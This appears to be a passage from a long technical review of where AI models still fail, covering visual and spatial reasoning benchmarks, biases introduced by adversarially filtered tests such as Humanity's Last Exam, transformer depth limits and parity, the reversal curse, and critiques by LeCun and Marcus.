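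Encoders trained to match pictures with text do very badly on small details. *Clipstral* (Csákány, 2026) introduced a test of recognising small things in full high-resolution pictures, and every encoder tested scored within 10 points of chance. The test is harsh because these encoders sum up the whole picture in one vector to compare it with text, while a language model usually receives a vector for every patch. The leading laboratories say little about how they train their encoders, so outsiders can't tell how many of a leading model's errors come from caption training.

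More can be lost when the model reasons in words. In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed Gemini 3 Pro a tangle of lines leading from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. The model described the cup's line as going left, curving down, running along the bottom and rising to the green bin. It had switched lines at a crossing and so swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core. A phrase like "curves down" fits several of the lines, whereas a person follows one line by eye.

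Chen and colleagues conclude that models compress shapes into language and lose the geometry. The models' written reasoning is weak evidence for this, because we can't tell from it whether the language model lost the geometry or the image encoder had already blurred it.

### Seeing, transforming and planning

People often use "spatial reasoning" for three different abilities: seeing accurately, transforming a scene mentally, and planning in space. Someone moving a sofa, for example, has to see how wide the sofa and the doorway are, imagine the sofa standing on its end, and work out the order of moves that gets it around the corner.

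A puzzle grid supplied as numbers tests transformation and planning without testing perception, since the model receives every cell's exact position and colour. Near-perfect scores on such puzzles suggest that leading models can transform and plan quite well when the input is exact. The scores don't prove that models can do the same in the physical world, because mentally rotating a chair requires working out what its hidden side looks like, whereas rotating a grid only requires rearranging numbers in rows and columns.

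The BabyVision results partly fit this picture. Models did relatively well on patterns that follow a rotation rule, where the best one scored 70%. The best model scored only 26.5% at finding identical shapes among near-lookalikes, which requires little except careful looking, while adults scored 80%. On mazes the best score was 30%. A simple search program can solve any maze written out as a grid, so the models probably had trouble seeing the walls. The worst results came from counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden behind others. The best model scored 20.5% and adults scored 100%. That task requires both accurate sight and a mental model of the stack, and we can't tell from the score which one failed.

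Guo and colleagues attributed 53% of 8,573 wrong answers to perception, 41% to a failure to infer something the picture implies, and only 5% to faulty reasoning. They defined perception broadly, including judgments of which way something faces and whether one thing will fit inside another. But they classed missed visual cues, which made up 21% of all the errors, as failures of inference. Counting those as perception errors would raise perception's share to about 74%.

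### How the tests developed

The early tests were very simple. *Vision language models are blind*, by Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), tested whether models could tell if two circles overlapped or count how many times two lines crossed. The expected human score was 100%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models, scored about 78%.

*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang et al., 2025) introduced VSI-Bench, a set of more than 5,000 questions about videos of indoor spaces, such as how far apart two pieces of furniture are. People scored 79% and the best model scored 45%. *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Yin, Wang et al., 2025) introduced MindCube, which shows a few views of a scene and asks about parts that aren't visible in all of them. Most models did little better than guessing.

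BabyVision, a benchmark published in January 2026, has 388 questions based on textbooks for children under 12 and on tests of visual development. They require almost no knowledge or reading. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. The comparisons with children are rough because the test was short and all the children came from one school, but the gap with adults is based on the whole benchmark.

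By November, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was scoring about 55% on the same questions without help. A method that changed how the model received and inspected images raised its score to about 81%.

Humanity's Sixth Sense, the October benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, tests whether models can infer what a picture implies. It excludes questions that became obvious once someone zoomed in. Only 15% of the original questions survived three rounds of review, and reviewers had to agree unanimously on each answer. People score so highly partly because this process removed the questions they would disagree on. Astra's score fell to 6.6% without the pictures, so it was clearly using them.

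The benchmark covers social situations too, but Astra did no better on the physical and spatial questions alone, scoring 53.6% against 94.9% for people. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives some examples. Asked whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all said no on every attempt, though the shelf had gaps. Shown a flag blowing toward the camera, all three said the wind was blowing from right to left.

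Some of the marking seems strict. For one question about a painting, the correct answer is that a traveller entered from the bottom edge, and the models got no credit for answering the lower-left side. But a few questions like this can't explain a 40-point gap. Elorian, an AI company, built the benchmark with Scale AI, which sells training data, so both have a commercial interest in showing that models are bad at visual tasks.

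### Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, which Google researchers published in November 2026, tests how reliably models do easy tasks, in text as well as in pictures. Kelly and colleagues began with failures that people had shared on social media, broke them down into individual skills, and wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to be simple to explain, easy for people without expertise, and shocking for a leading model to get wrong. At least one earlier model also had to have failed it.

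The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. Of the 544 questions, 316 include pictures and 228 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Google has published 112 questions and keeps the rest private. In one question, the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

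The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The main score is stricter because a model gets credit for a family of questions only if it solves all four versions consistently across repeated attempts. The five averaged 85.8% on that score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader.

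Part of the drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time. All five models could solve every family when they needed only one success in several attempts, so the leading models can answer these questions but don't do so every time. Weaker models were far less consistent. Across all 18 models, the gap between best and reliable performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

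Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas, 31% of all errors involved a position, direction or path in an image, and another 23% involved miscounting distinct objects. Only 58% of the questions included pictures, so an answer about a picture was at least about twice as likely to be wrong as an answer about text.

Extra reasoning improved answers to visual questions far less than answers to text and symbol questions. One explanation is that a model can recheck a sum by writing it out again, but rechecking a picture only helps if the detail it missed is still available to it. That can't be the whole explanation for the leading models, because they often got the same picture right on another try, so some of the information evidently reached them and they used it unreliably.

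### How hard developers tried

The best evidence of commercial pressure comes from computer use. An agent that clicks the wrong button is useless, and a slow one is not much better. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it also updated its coding agent Codex to make computer use faster. In the company's simulations of OSWorld 2.0, Astra needed about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Screens are an unusually favourable case because the software that draws a button has a record of its exact position, so developers can easily produce labelled examples. A holiday photo comes with no such record of the distance between two parked cars.

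Demand extends well beyond screens. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) describes 200 tasks that Google DeepMind assembled from ten industries. Agents have to turn architectural drawings, engineering schematics and medical scans into reports, spreadsheets and marked-up images. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 57% on the harder grading criteria, which Google designed to separate strong models. Poor vision is only one possible reason for the 43% shortfall, since the tasks also require professional knowledge and sustained work.

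Developers also helped document the weakness. Employees of Moonshot, Alibaba and StepFun, which all build multimodal models, co-wrote BabyVision, and the team collected 1,400 extra questions for training experiments. At least three developers therefore had staff who knew about the problem in January 2026 and were working on it.

Companies' heavy spending on robotics and driving is harder to count as pressure on these models. Many driverless cars measure distance with lasers and use networks built for driving, so that work may do little to help a chatbot judge depth. Elorian argues that research on models has concentrated on code, mathematics, books and exam questions, and that most "visual" benchmarks test the same skills with a picture attached. If so, researchers have targeted spatial skill less than its commercial value would suggest.

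### Training on spatial questions

If captions omit spatial facts, an obvious remedy is to train models on questions about them. In 2024, researchers working on a model called SpatialVLM used depth-estimation software to generate about two billion such questions from ten million ordinary photographs. Some of the researchers behind VSI-Bench later trained a model called Cambrian-S on 590,000 spatial questions, which raised its score on the benchmark by about 30 points. It still did poorly on much longer videos.

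Yin and colleagues trained a small model to map a scene before answering. Its accuracy on MindCube rose from 37.8% to 60.8%, and reinforcement learning raised it further to 70.7%. The map gives the model a written record of positions that it can reason about. The result shows that at least some of this skill can be trained. But the training questions resembled the test questions in both cases, so the gains may not carry over to unfamiliar scenes.

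### Giving models a better look

Other remedies change what the model receives or let it re-examine the image. *ResVision* (2026) combines a different method of resizing images with a way to inspect parts of them without losing the context. With it, Kimi K3's score on BabyVision, averaged over three runs, rose from 55.1% to 80.8%, which closed about two-thirds of the gap with adults. A rival method, VISTA, reached 59.4%.

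A gain that large means the original picture contained much of the information Kimi K3 had missed, and the model could use it after a better look. The method helped much less on tests where Kimi K3 already did well. On BLINK, a set of classic computer-vision problems, its score rose from about 85% to 89%.

Guo and colleagues tried a more general remedy on 388 of their tasks. They ran models inside coding agents, which can crop, enlarge and measure an image with software. Anthropic's Claude Code raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.8% to 51.3% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 41.2% to 57.7%, using more than 42,000 reasoning tokens per task. OpenAI's Codex added 4.9 points to one model's score and 7.5 to another's, with far less computation. The best result with tools was 59.3%, for GPT-6 Astra in Codex.

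The tools helped with some causes of failure and not others. These are the numbers of failures across the four combinations of model and agent:

| Cause of failure | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object or role | 181 | 147 |
| Missed cue | 154 | 110 |
| Size or fit | 137 | 105 |
| Facing direction | 117 | 93 |
| Overlap in the image mistaken for alignment in depth | 102 | 101 |
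| All causes | 944 | 759 |

Enlarging an image often reveals a cue that the model missed, but it doesn't add information about depth. Depth errors barely changed. Scores rose by only 4.8 points on questions about what a person in the scene could reach, compared with 30.6 points on questions about visual patterns.

Looking at an image for longer can also make answers worse. Agents sometimes reasoned their way out of a correct first impression, and failed runs took more steps than successful ones. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of 161 questions about scientific images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored 60%, compared with Sol's 59%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, 64%.

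Sending a model more frames from a video helps. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.9 points higher on the Humanity's Sixth Sense clips when it received 500 frames instead of 10. Having a model draw its answer has been less successful so far. On the version of BabyVision for image generators, the best model solved 18.3% of the problems and none of the mazes.

Raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum gave uneven results. Its score rose from 41% to 56% on questions about whether an object would fit or an action would work, but was 22% at both settings on questions about what someone could reach. Differences of a few points mean little because the 522 questions were spread over eleven categories, but the unchanged score on reach gives no sign that longer reasoning would help on those questions.

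### Which part still lags

The most persistent weakness is judging depth and physical layout from a flat image. Models have become much better at finding things on screens and at noticing small details when they have tools to inspect them. They can also rotate and rearrange a grid supplied as numbers. But in Guo and colleagues' experiment, cropping and zooming reduced every other major kind of visual error and did almost nothing for errors about depth.

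Guo and colleagues attribute this to depth lost in the picture, which zooming in can't recover. Yet people answered 94.9% of the physical and spatial questions correctly from the same flat pictures. Shadows, overlaps and familiar sizes apparently gave them enough information, so the models must be failing to use cues that are in the pictures.

The failure also differs between developers' models. On the questions about reach, Astra scored 22% at maximum effort and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%, though Astra was nine points ahead on the benchmark as a whole. Not every current model shares whatever limits Astra on those questions.

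The best models are also inconsistent. They can count the mugs and read the neon sign, but not every time. An occasional mistake is a nuisance in a chat but more serious for a robot, which will drop a lot of books if it misjudges one shelf in fifty.

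## Tests built from questions that models fail

Anyone can make a good model look weak by choosing the questions after seeing its answers. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, note that a tester could give any imperfect model a test containing only questions it gets wrong. The model would score zero, however rare its mistakes were. Adversarial selection is a milder version of this, in which test builders keep the candidate questions that current models miss.

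### How a model with 80% accuracy can score zero

Suppose a test builder writes 1,000 questions, and model A has an 80% chance of getting each one right. A misses about 200, and the builder keeps those as the new test. A's recorded score on the new test is zero. But all the misses were bad luck, so if A takes the test again, it will get about 160 of the 200 right, or 80%.

Real models also have lasting gaps. Suppose instead that A always gets 700 of the questions right, gets another 200 right half the time, and never gets the last 100. Its overall accuracy is still 80%, and it still misses about 200 questions: the 100 it never gets and 100 of the uncertain ones. On a second attempt at those 200, it gets about 50 right, or 25%. If p is the model's chance of success on each candidate question, its expected score on the second attempt is:

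second score = average of p(1 − p)/average of (1 − p)

This gives A a score of 80% in the first example and 25% in the second. A would score zero if it repeated every mistake, so a second attempt indicates how many of the misses were bad luck. But 25% is a poor estimate of A's accuracy on the kind of question the builder set out to write, because the test no longer includes the 700 questions that A always gets right.

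The builder can remove most of the questions that A missed by chance by running A more than once. If the test keeps only questions that A fails three times in a row, about 25 of the 200 uncertain ones remain, along with the 100 that A never gets right. A then scores about 10% on a fourth attempt. The new test identifies A's real gaps more accurately, but it overstates how often A fails in general even more than the old one did.

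### Who loses most from the filter

Suppose model B is as accurate as A but knows slightly different things. B always gets right 40 of the 100 questions that A always gets wrong, and always gets wrong 40 of the 700 that A always gets right. They have the same chance of getting each of the other questions right. Both are right on 80% of the 1,000 questions, but on the 200 that the builder kept, B scores about 45% and A scores 25%. The test leaves out the 40 questions that B gets wrong and A gets right, because the builder removed questions that A answered correctly.

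Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found this effect in real models. They filtered four language tests with each of 18 models in turn. The filter trained simple classifiers on a model's internal representations and dropped the questions that the classifiers usually got right. Apart from the very weakest models, which had no room to fall, nearly every model dropped several places in the ranking when the filter used the same underlying model.

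The rest of the ranking became unstable too. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After one of the strongest models filtered the questions, none scored above 45%, and random guessing among the three possible answers would get 33%. With scores this close, a few questions could move a model several places.

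Bowman and Dahl worry that a researcher could top such a leaderboard with a model that makes different mistakes from the filtering model, but not fewer. One way would be to avoid training on the data that the filtering model was trained on.

Adversarial selection also raises the share of questions whose answer key is wrong. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 candidate questions have the wrong answer in the key, and a model gets 80% of the other 950 right. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a correct answer to them is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

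Phang and colleagues also found that the stronger the filtering model, the less human annotators had agreed about the questions that remained. Those questions may have been hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. Bowman and Dahl give the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would probably say no, but some regulators have argued that it does, so a model that answers yes hasn't shown any lack of ability.

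### HellaSwag, Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

Adversarial selection became popular in language research around 2018, as models overtook human scores on one standard test after another. SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense from 2018, used a model to filter out easy questions. Its 2019 successor, HellaSwag, used stronger models for the filtering.

Adversarial NLI, published in 2020, had people write new examples instead of filtering old ones. The writers had an incentive to fool the model and learned immediately whether they had succeeded. In each of the three rounds, the new model had also trained on the examples from earlier rounds. Phang and colleagues later tested their own models on the examples. In the last two rounds, most models scored at about chance, but RoBERTa-Large, the model the writers had been trying to fool, scored well below chance. A model that simply didn't know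 the answers would score at about chance, so this result came at least partly from how the questions were chosen.

In 2021 Dynabench turned the method into a permanent platform where people could keep writing examples to fool current models. According to its documentation, ordinary benchmarks saturate and researchers overfit to them. Bowman and Dahl agreed that many benchmarks were broken, but thought that collecting examples that models fail was "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. It can even leave whole skills that a task requires out of the test, because the model used to filter examples already performs them well. They wanted tests that cover the task properly, have reliable answers, include enough questions to detect real differences, and don't favour socially biased models.

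### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam because older tests had become too easy. Models were already scoring above 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic subjects, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The organisers invited experts around the world to submit questions and offered $500,000 in prizes.

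For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), experts had to try each question on several leading models, including OpenAI's o1, before they could submit it. If the question had an exact answer, all the models had to get it wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions went on to human review, and the final exam has 2,500.

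About four out of five attempts to defeat the models failed. Writers could revise a question and try again, so there were fewer than 70,000 separate questions. Still, the models look much stronger by this measure than in the exam's first results, in which o1 had the best score on the full set with 8.0%. Phan and colleagues say the low scores were "partially by design".

Bad luck explains little of o1's 8% score. The model had helped to filter the questions, so its official result was in effect a second attempt. It would have scored much higher if most of its earlier misses had been due to chance. The remaining questions were either too hard for o1 or had wrong answers in the key.

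In some cases the answer key seems to have been wrong. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, compared the exam's chemistry and biology answers with published research in 2025. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% were incorrect or misleading. The exam's reviewers had been told they didn't have to fully verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people have made only five atoms of oganesson, and that it is probably a solid.

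The organisers then ran their own checks. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a sample from biology, chemistry and health, and with 15.4% in a broader check. The 18% figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, which is closer to what FutureHouse did, so much of the dispute is about how many experts have to object. Phan and colleagues also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they would update in response to such complaints.

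Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 as written, repaired 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. The repaired and uncertain questions, nearly three-quarters of the total, didn't all necessarily have wrong answers, because the review also looked for defects in the worked explanations, and some uncertain questions needed a specialist the team didn't have. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the question or answer had been wrong. Some of that gain may be artificial, because the checkers used models' solutions as part of their evidence.

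In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Comparing this directly with o1's 8.0% exaggerates the improvement, because o1 had no tools, and a model that can search the web can look up obscure facts.

Results on HLE-Diamond suggest that most of the improvement was real. The exam's makers produced this refined version with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* specifies that models answer them without tools. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and GPT-6 Astra scored 64% in October 2026. Better answer keys may have helped, but the 7 to 10 points that Zhai and colleagues found are small next to a rise of about 60 points. Both models scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but Opus scored 58% and Astra 50% on the knowledge questions,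 so the remaining difficulty is mostly in remembering specialised facts.

### New tests under old names

When models have nearly mastered a test, its builders often release a harder one under the same name, as the ARC Prize Foundation did with its puzzles and games. Artificial Analysis, for example, has replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 and FrontierCode 1.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0. A plot of "the Terminal-Bench score" over the years may climb, fall at each new version and never reach the maximum. This would look like a persistent weakness even if models had mastered all the original tasks and the new ones tested something else.

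CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, shows how much the choice of questions affects scores. Its second version has 70 problems, but Artificial Analysis scores models on only 40, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models each solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on those 40. If it can also solve the excluded 30, its score on the full set would be about 84%. This filter is much less strict than the one used for Humanity's Last Exam, because it keeps a problem if even one of the seven models missed it once.

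Scores that combine several tests change in the same way. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, from its Intelligence Index in September 2026 because it considered the test saturated. In October the company replaced or upgraded several other tests. The top model led the best open-weight model (one whose parameters its developer releases or plans to release) by 3 points in the previous version of the index and by 12 in the new one. Most of that increase probably came from the new mix of tests.

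At the same time, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index, which tracks models over the years on one continuous scale. Readers who want to know how fast AI is improving need a scale like this, while the main index is better for comparing models currently on sale.

### The case for hard questions

Ordinary sampling becomes wasteful as models improve. If a model fails 2% of the time, someone has to write and check 1,000 random questions to find about 20 failures. Filtering out the questions that models answer correctly lets experts spend most of their time on the failures, which makes sense for a developer deciding what to fix next.

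Bowman and Dahl recognise that going from 98% to 98.1% accuracy removes the same share of a model's errors as going from 80% to 81%, but takes a much larger test to detect. They suggest that researchers could hold occasional adversarial competitions alongside regular, ordinary tests. Phang and colleagues also defend parts of the method. They note that filtered tests are harder for almost every model, and that questions on which people disagree can be useful if the scoring allows more than one reasonable answer.

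If test builders keep replacing the questions that models have mastered, the latest version of the test shows where models still fail, which a saturated test cannot do. Finding out whether failures are becoming rarer also requires a fixed test.

### Checking that a weakness is real

A tester who suspects that models are bad at reading supermarket shelves could collect photographs from many supermarkets, pick 500 at random and write one question about each before running any model. If a model gets 80% right, the margin of error is about 3.5 points. That result applies to supermarket shelves in general, unlike a score on photographs that models had already failed.

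Running each question several times separates bad luck from a lasting weakness. A model with a 50% chance of success will fail five times in a row only about 3% of the time, so five failures suggest that something about the question is hard for it. Failing a question once during filtering is much weaker evidence, since the best models could answer nearly all of Kelly and colleagues' filtered questions on a single try.

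The tester should also try models that played no part in choosing the questions. These models should preferably come from another developer, because Phang and colleagues found that the penalty extends to models trained separately from the same base. If models of similar overall strength that weren't used to choose the questions fail just as often, the weakness probably isn't specific to the filtering model.

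None of these checks catches a wrong answer key, because every model will keep failing a question whose official answer is false. Catching one requires people to answer the same questions as the models. A human average on the unfiltered questions isn't enough, because people may also do worse on the questions that remain after filtering. On BabyVision, adults averaged 94.1% on the same questions on which the best model initially scored about half, so faulty questions can't explain much of that gap. Humanity's Last Exam covers too many specialisms for any one person's score on the whole exam to be a fair comparison. If the key is wrong wherever the experts disagreed with it in the broader check, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%, only 11 points above Fable 5.2.

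## Architectural limits or missing training signal

When a weakness shows up even on a fair test, the right response depends on its cause. Developers can waste money on extra training data when a model's design can't do the job, or years on a new design when the old one only lacked suitable examples.

A weakness is architectural if no feasible training of the same design removes it. It comes from a missing training signal if the same design learns the ability once developers supply suitable data or rewards. One successful training run rules out an architectural limit. For instance, the small model that learned to map a scene before answering questions about it gained more than 30 points with no change of design. Failed runs can't prove an architectural limit, because a different data set might work, so proving one requires a mathematical proof that covers every possible training run.

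In an intermediate case, some setting of a network's parameters would solve the task, but training never reaches it. Training uses gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps that each reduce the error, so it can miss a solution that no gradual path leads to. Researchers can test for this by setting the parameters by hand. If the hand-built network solves the task but trained networks of the same design fail, training is failing to find a solution that the design allows.

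### One pass through a fixed number of layers

Nearly all language models are transformers. To produce a token, a transformer runs the text so far through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions in the text at once, and each position can collect information from earlier ones. A transformer can therefore do a very large number of operations in parallel, but only a limited number one after another.

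*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reviews proofs that make this limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. The gates include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of gate layers, however long the input. A transformer that stores its numbers with realistic precision can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass.

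Suppose a prompt lists the direct bus routes among thousands of towns and asks whether a passenger can get from one town to another. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives this kind of problem as an example of one that a transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size probably can't solve in one pass. This limit is only probable because, as of August 2026, nobody had proved that TC⁰ excludes any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

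The theorems also concern inputs that grow without limit, while real prompts are finite and real networks are quite deep. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, counted the operations that must happen in sequence. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a network can add two pairs at once and then add the results. They calculated that Google's open model Gemma 3 27B can perform at most 11,662 consecutive steps per pass. Doubling the length of the text raises that limit by only 20. So the theory rules out solving every bus map in one pass, but it doesn't indicate whether a particular model can handle a map of 50 towns.

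### What written steps add

A model that writes out its reasoning gets another pass through all its layers for every token, and it can read what it has already written. On the bus problem, it can list the towns within one ride, then those within two, and continue until it reaches the destination or runs out of new towns.

The problems a transformer can solve depend on how many steps it can take. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer gains little if its steps increase only with the logarithm of the input's length, because it still can't solve anything outside TC⁰. If the steps can increase as fast as some fixed power of the length, an idealised transformer can solve every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on steps, it can run any program.

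In the proofs, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer can't store the tape, so it writes down each move and each symbol. To find the symbol on the current square, it adds up its past moves to get its position, finds the last time it was there, and reads the symbol it wrote then.

Experiments agree with the theory about single passes. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested small transformers on tracking five items through a series of shuffles. When the models didn't write out intermediate steps, their accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as random guessing among five.

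The limited depth of a single pass might also explain why models failed the ARC puzzles when they answered immediately and succeeded once they reasoned at length. The theory doesn't establish this, because the grids are small and one pass might have been deep enough. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) adds that proving written steps can solve a problem doesn't show that a model can learn to use them.

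### Parity and the search for a solution

A string of bits has odd parity if it contains an odd number of 1s, and even parity otherwise. The string 1011 has three 1s, so its parity is odd. Parity lies within TC⁰. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak set a transformer's parameters by hand so that it computed parity in one pass, but training did not find such a solution.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all strings of a given length. For 101-bit strings, parity has a sensitivity of 101, because flipping any bit changes the answer. The sensitivity of a majority vote is about 8, and that of returning the first bit is 1.

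"Why Are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?" proves that a transformer computing a very sensitive function is fragile to small changes in its parameters. One such function is parity, which is whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s. On long strings, even a tiny random change to the parameters of a network that computes parity makes it about as inaccurate as one that always answers halfway between odd and even. Gradient descent therefore has to find the right parameters almost exactly.

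Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Solutions for parity became more fragile as the strings got longer, while solutions for the less sensitive tasks hardly changed. Some runs on 25-bit strings did succeed, with a sudden drop in error, so training can find a solution at that length, though with difficulty.

Writing out intermediate steps removes most of the difficulty. For 1011, the model writes the parity so far after each bit: odd, odd, even, odd. Each word depends only on the previous word and the next bit. In the experiments, fragility stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) has since proved a much better guarantee for learning parity with written steps than without.

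In a different version of the problem, gradient descent can get no useful signal. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) studies the parity of a hidden subset of the bits, where the model must discover the subset from examples. If the model has the subset wrong by a single bit, it answers correctly exactly half the time, no better than if it had every bit wrong. The paper proves that, without intermediate steps, a learner with slightly imprecise gradients can't find the subset in a feasible number of attempts. This resembles reinforcement learning on a problem that the model never solves, where every attempt earns the same reward.

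These results concern toy problems, and Hahn and Rofin's theorem applies only to extremely long strings and to encoders, in which every position can see the whole input, unlike in the models behind chatbots. Older recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a summary forward, learn parity easily and extend it to longer strings. The transformer's design therefore contributes to the weakness, though training on written steps can overcome it.

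### The reversal curse

In September 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", which they called the reversal curse. After they fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that a named person composed a fictional piece of music, the models couldn't supply the name when asked who composed the piece. The effect also appeared with real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but identified the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time.

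Models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. This suggests that the network can represent the reversed relation and that the failure comes from how it stores facts during training. When a text states A before B, next-word prediction trains the model to produce B from A but not A from B.

In 2024, Olga Golovneva and colleagues kept the same model design but trained on text in reverse order as well as normal order, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. The models did far better on reversed questions, so by the test above, much of the reversal curse comes from a missing training signal. The curse doesn't imply that a model can't reason about a relation in both directions, and it matters less for famous facts, which appear online in both orders, or when a model can search the web.

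| Task | Can the network represent a solution? | Does ordinary training find it? | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a route on a very large map in one pass | Probably not | No | Written steps |
| Parity of a long string in one pass | Yes | Rarely | Written steps |
| Recalling a fact in the opposite order from the text | Yes | Often not | Text in both orders |

### LeCun, Marcus and the critics of frozen models

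Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that predicting text is the wrong foundation for intelligence because much of what people know about the physical world is too obvious for anyone to write down. He wants systems to learn a world model, an internal model of how things behave, and use it to predict the results of actions. The model would predict abstract features of a scene, since most details, such as the exact movement of every leaf, are unpredictable and unimportant.

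Current models' errors about depth in photographs are good evidence for part of this. But those errors might come from training image encoders on captions, a problem that better data could fix. Models have also worked out how unfamiliar environments behave. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra wrote down rules for what each object did and used them to plan. Those games are tidy and fully visible, so success in them doesn't refute LeCun's point about kitchens and streets.

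In 2023 LeCun also argued that generating text one token at a time was doomed because errors compound. He used the same p^n formula that applies to long tasks, and it overstates the problem in both cases because models can repair some of their mistakes.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that neural networks lack proper operations over variables. A person who understands "reverse the list" can apply it to any list, but a network trained on examples may fail on lists unlike those it has seen. Transformers trained on parity, the task of telling whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s, tend to fail on strings longer than those in training, which supports his argument. Marcus has long recommended hybrids that combine neural networks with symbolic programs.

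One reply is that a language model can write a program. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to navigate, fight, predict the patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened. Marcus counts such systems as evidence for his view. In July 2025 he wrote that o3 and Grok 4, which did better when they could run code, had accidentally vindicated the hybrid approach. He has a point, although he had expected people to build much more of the symbolic machinery themselves.

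Other critics stress that a model's parameters stay fixed after release. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that employees are valuable largely because they learn from their mistakes over months, while a model starts each session without the lessons of earlier ones. That September, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, called language models a dead end because they don't learn from continuing experience.

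Developers have responded mostly with better memory. OpenAI lets Astra keep notes when its context window, the text it can work with at once, fills up. The model can also search earlier windows for a requirement or test result missing from its notes. On a test of retrieving particular passages in texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3%, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Notes can record why a repair failed last week, but it is less clear that they can replace practice. A violin student doesn't improve much by reading another student's notes. Test-time training, in which a network adjusts its parameters for each ARC puzzle, shows that current methods can support learning after deployment. Doing this for months without damaging old skills is much harder, and success on short puzzles doesn't show that anyone has solved that problem.

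### How their predictions did

| Prediction | Date | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
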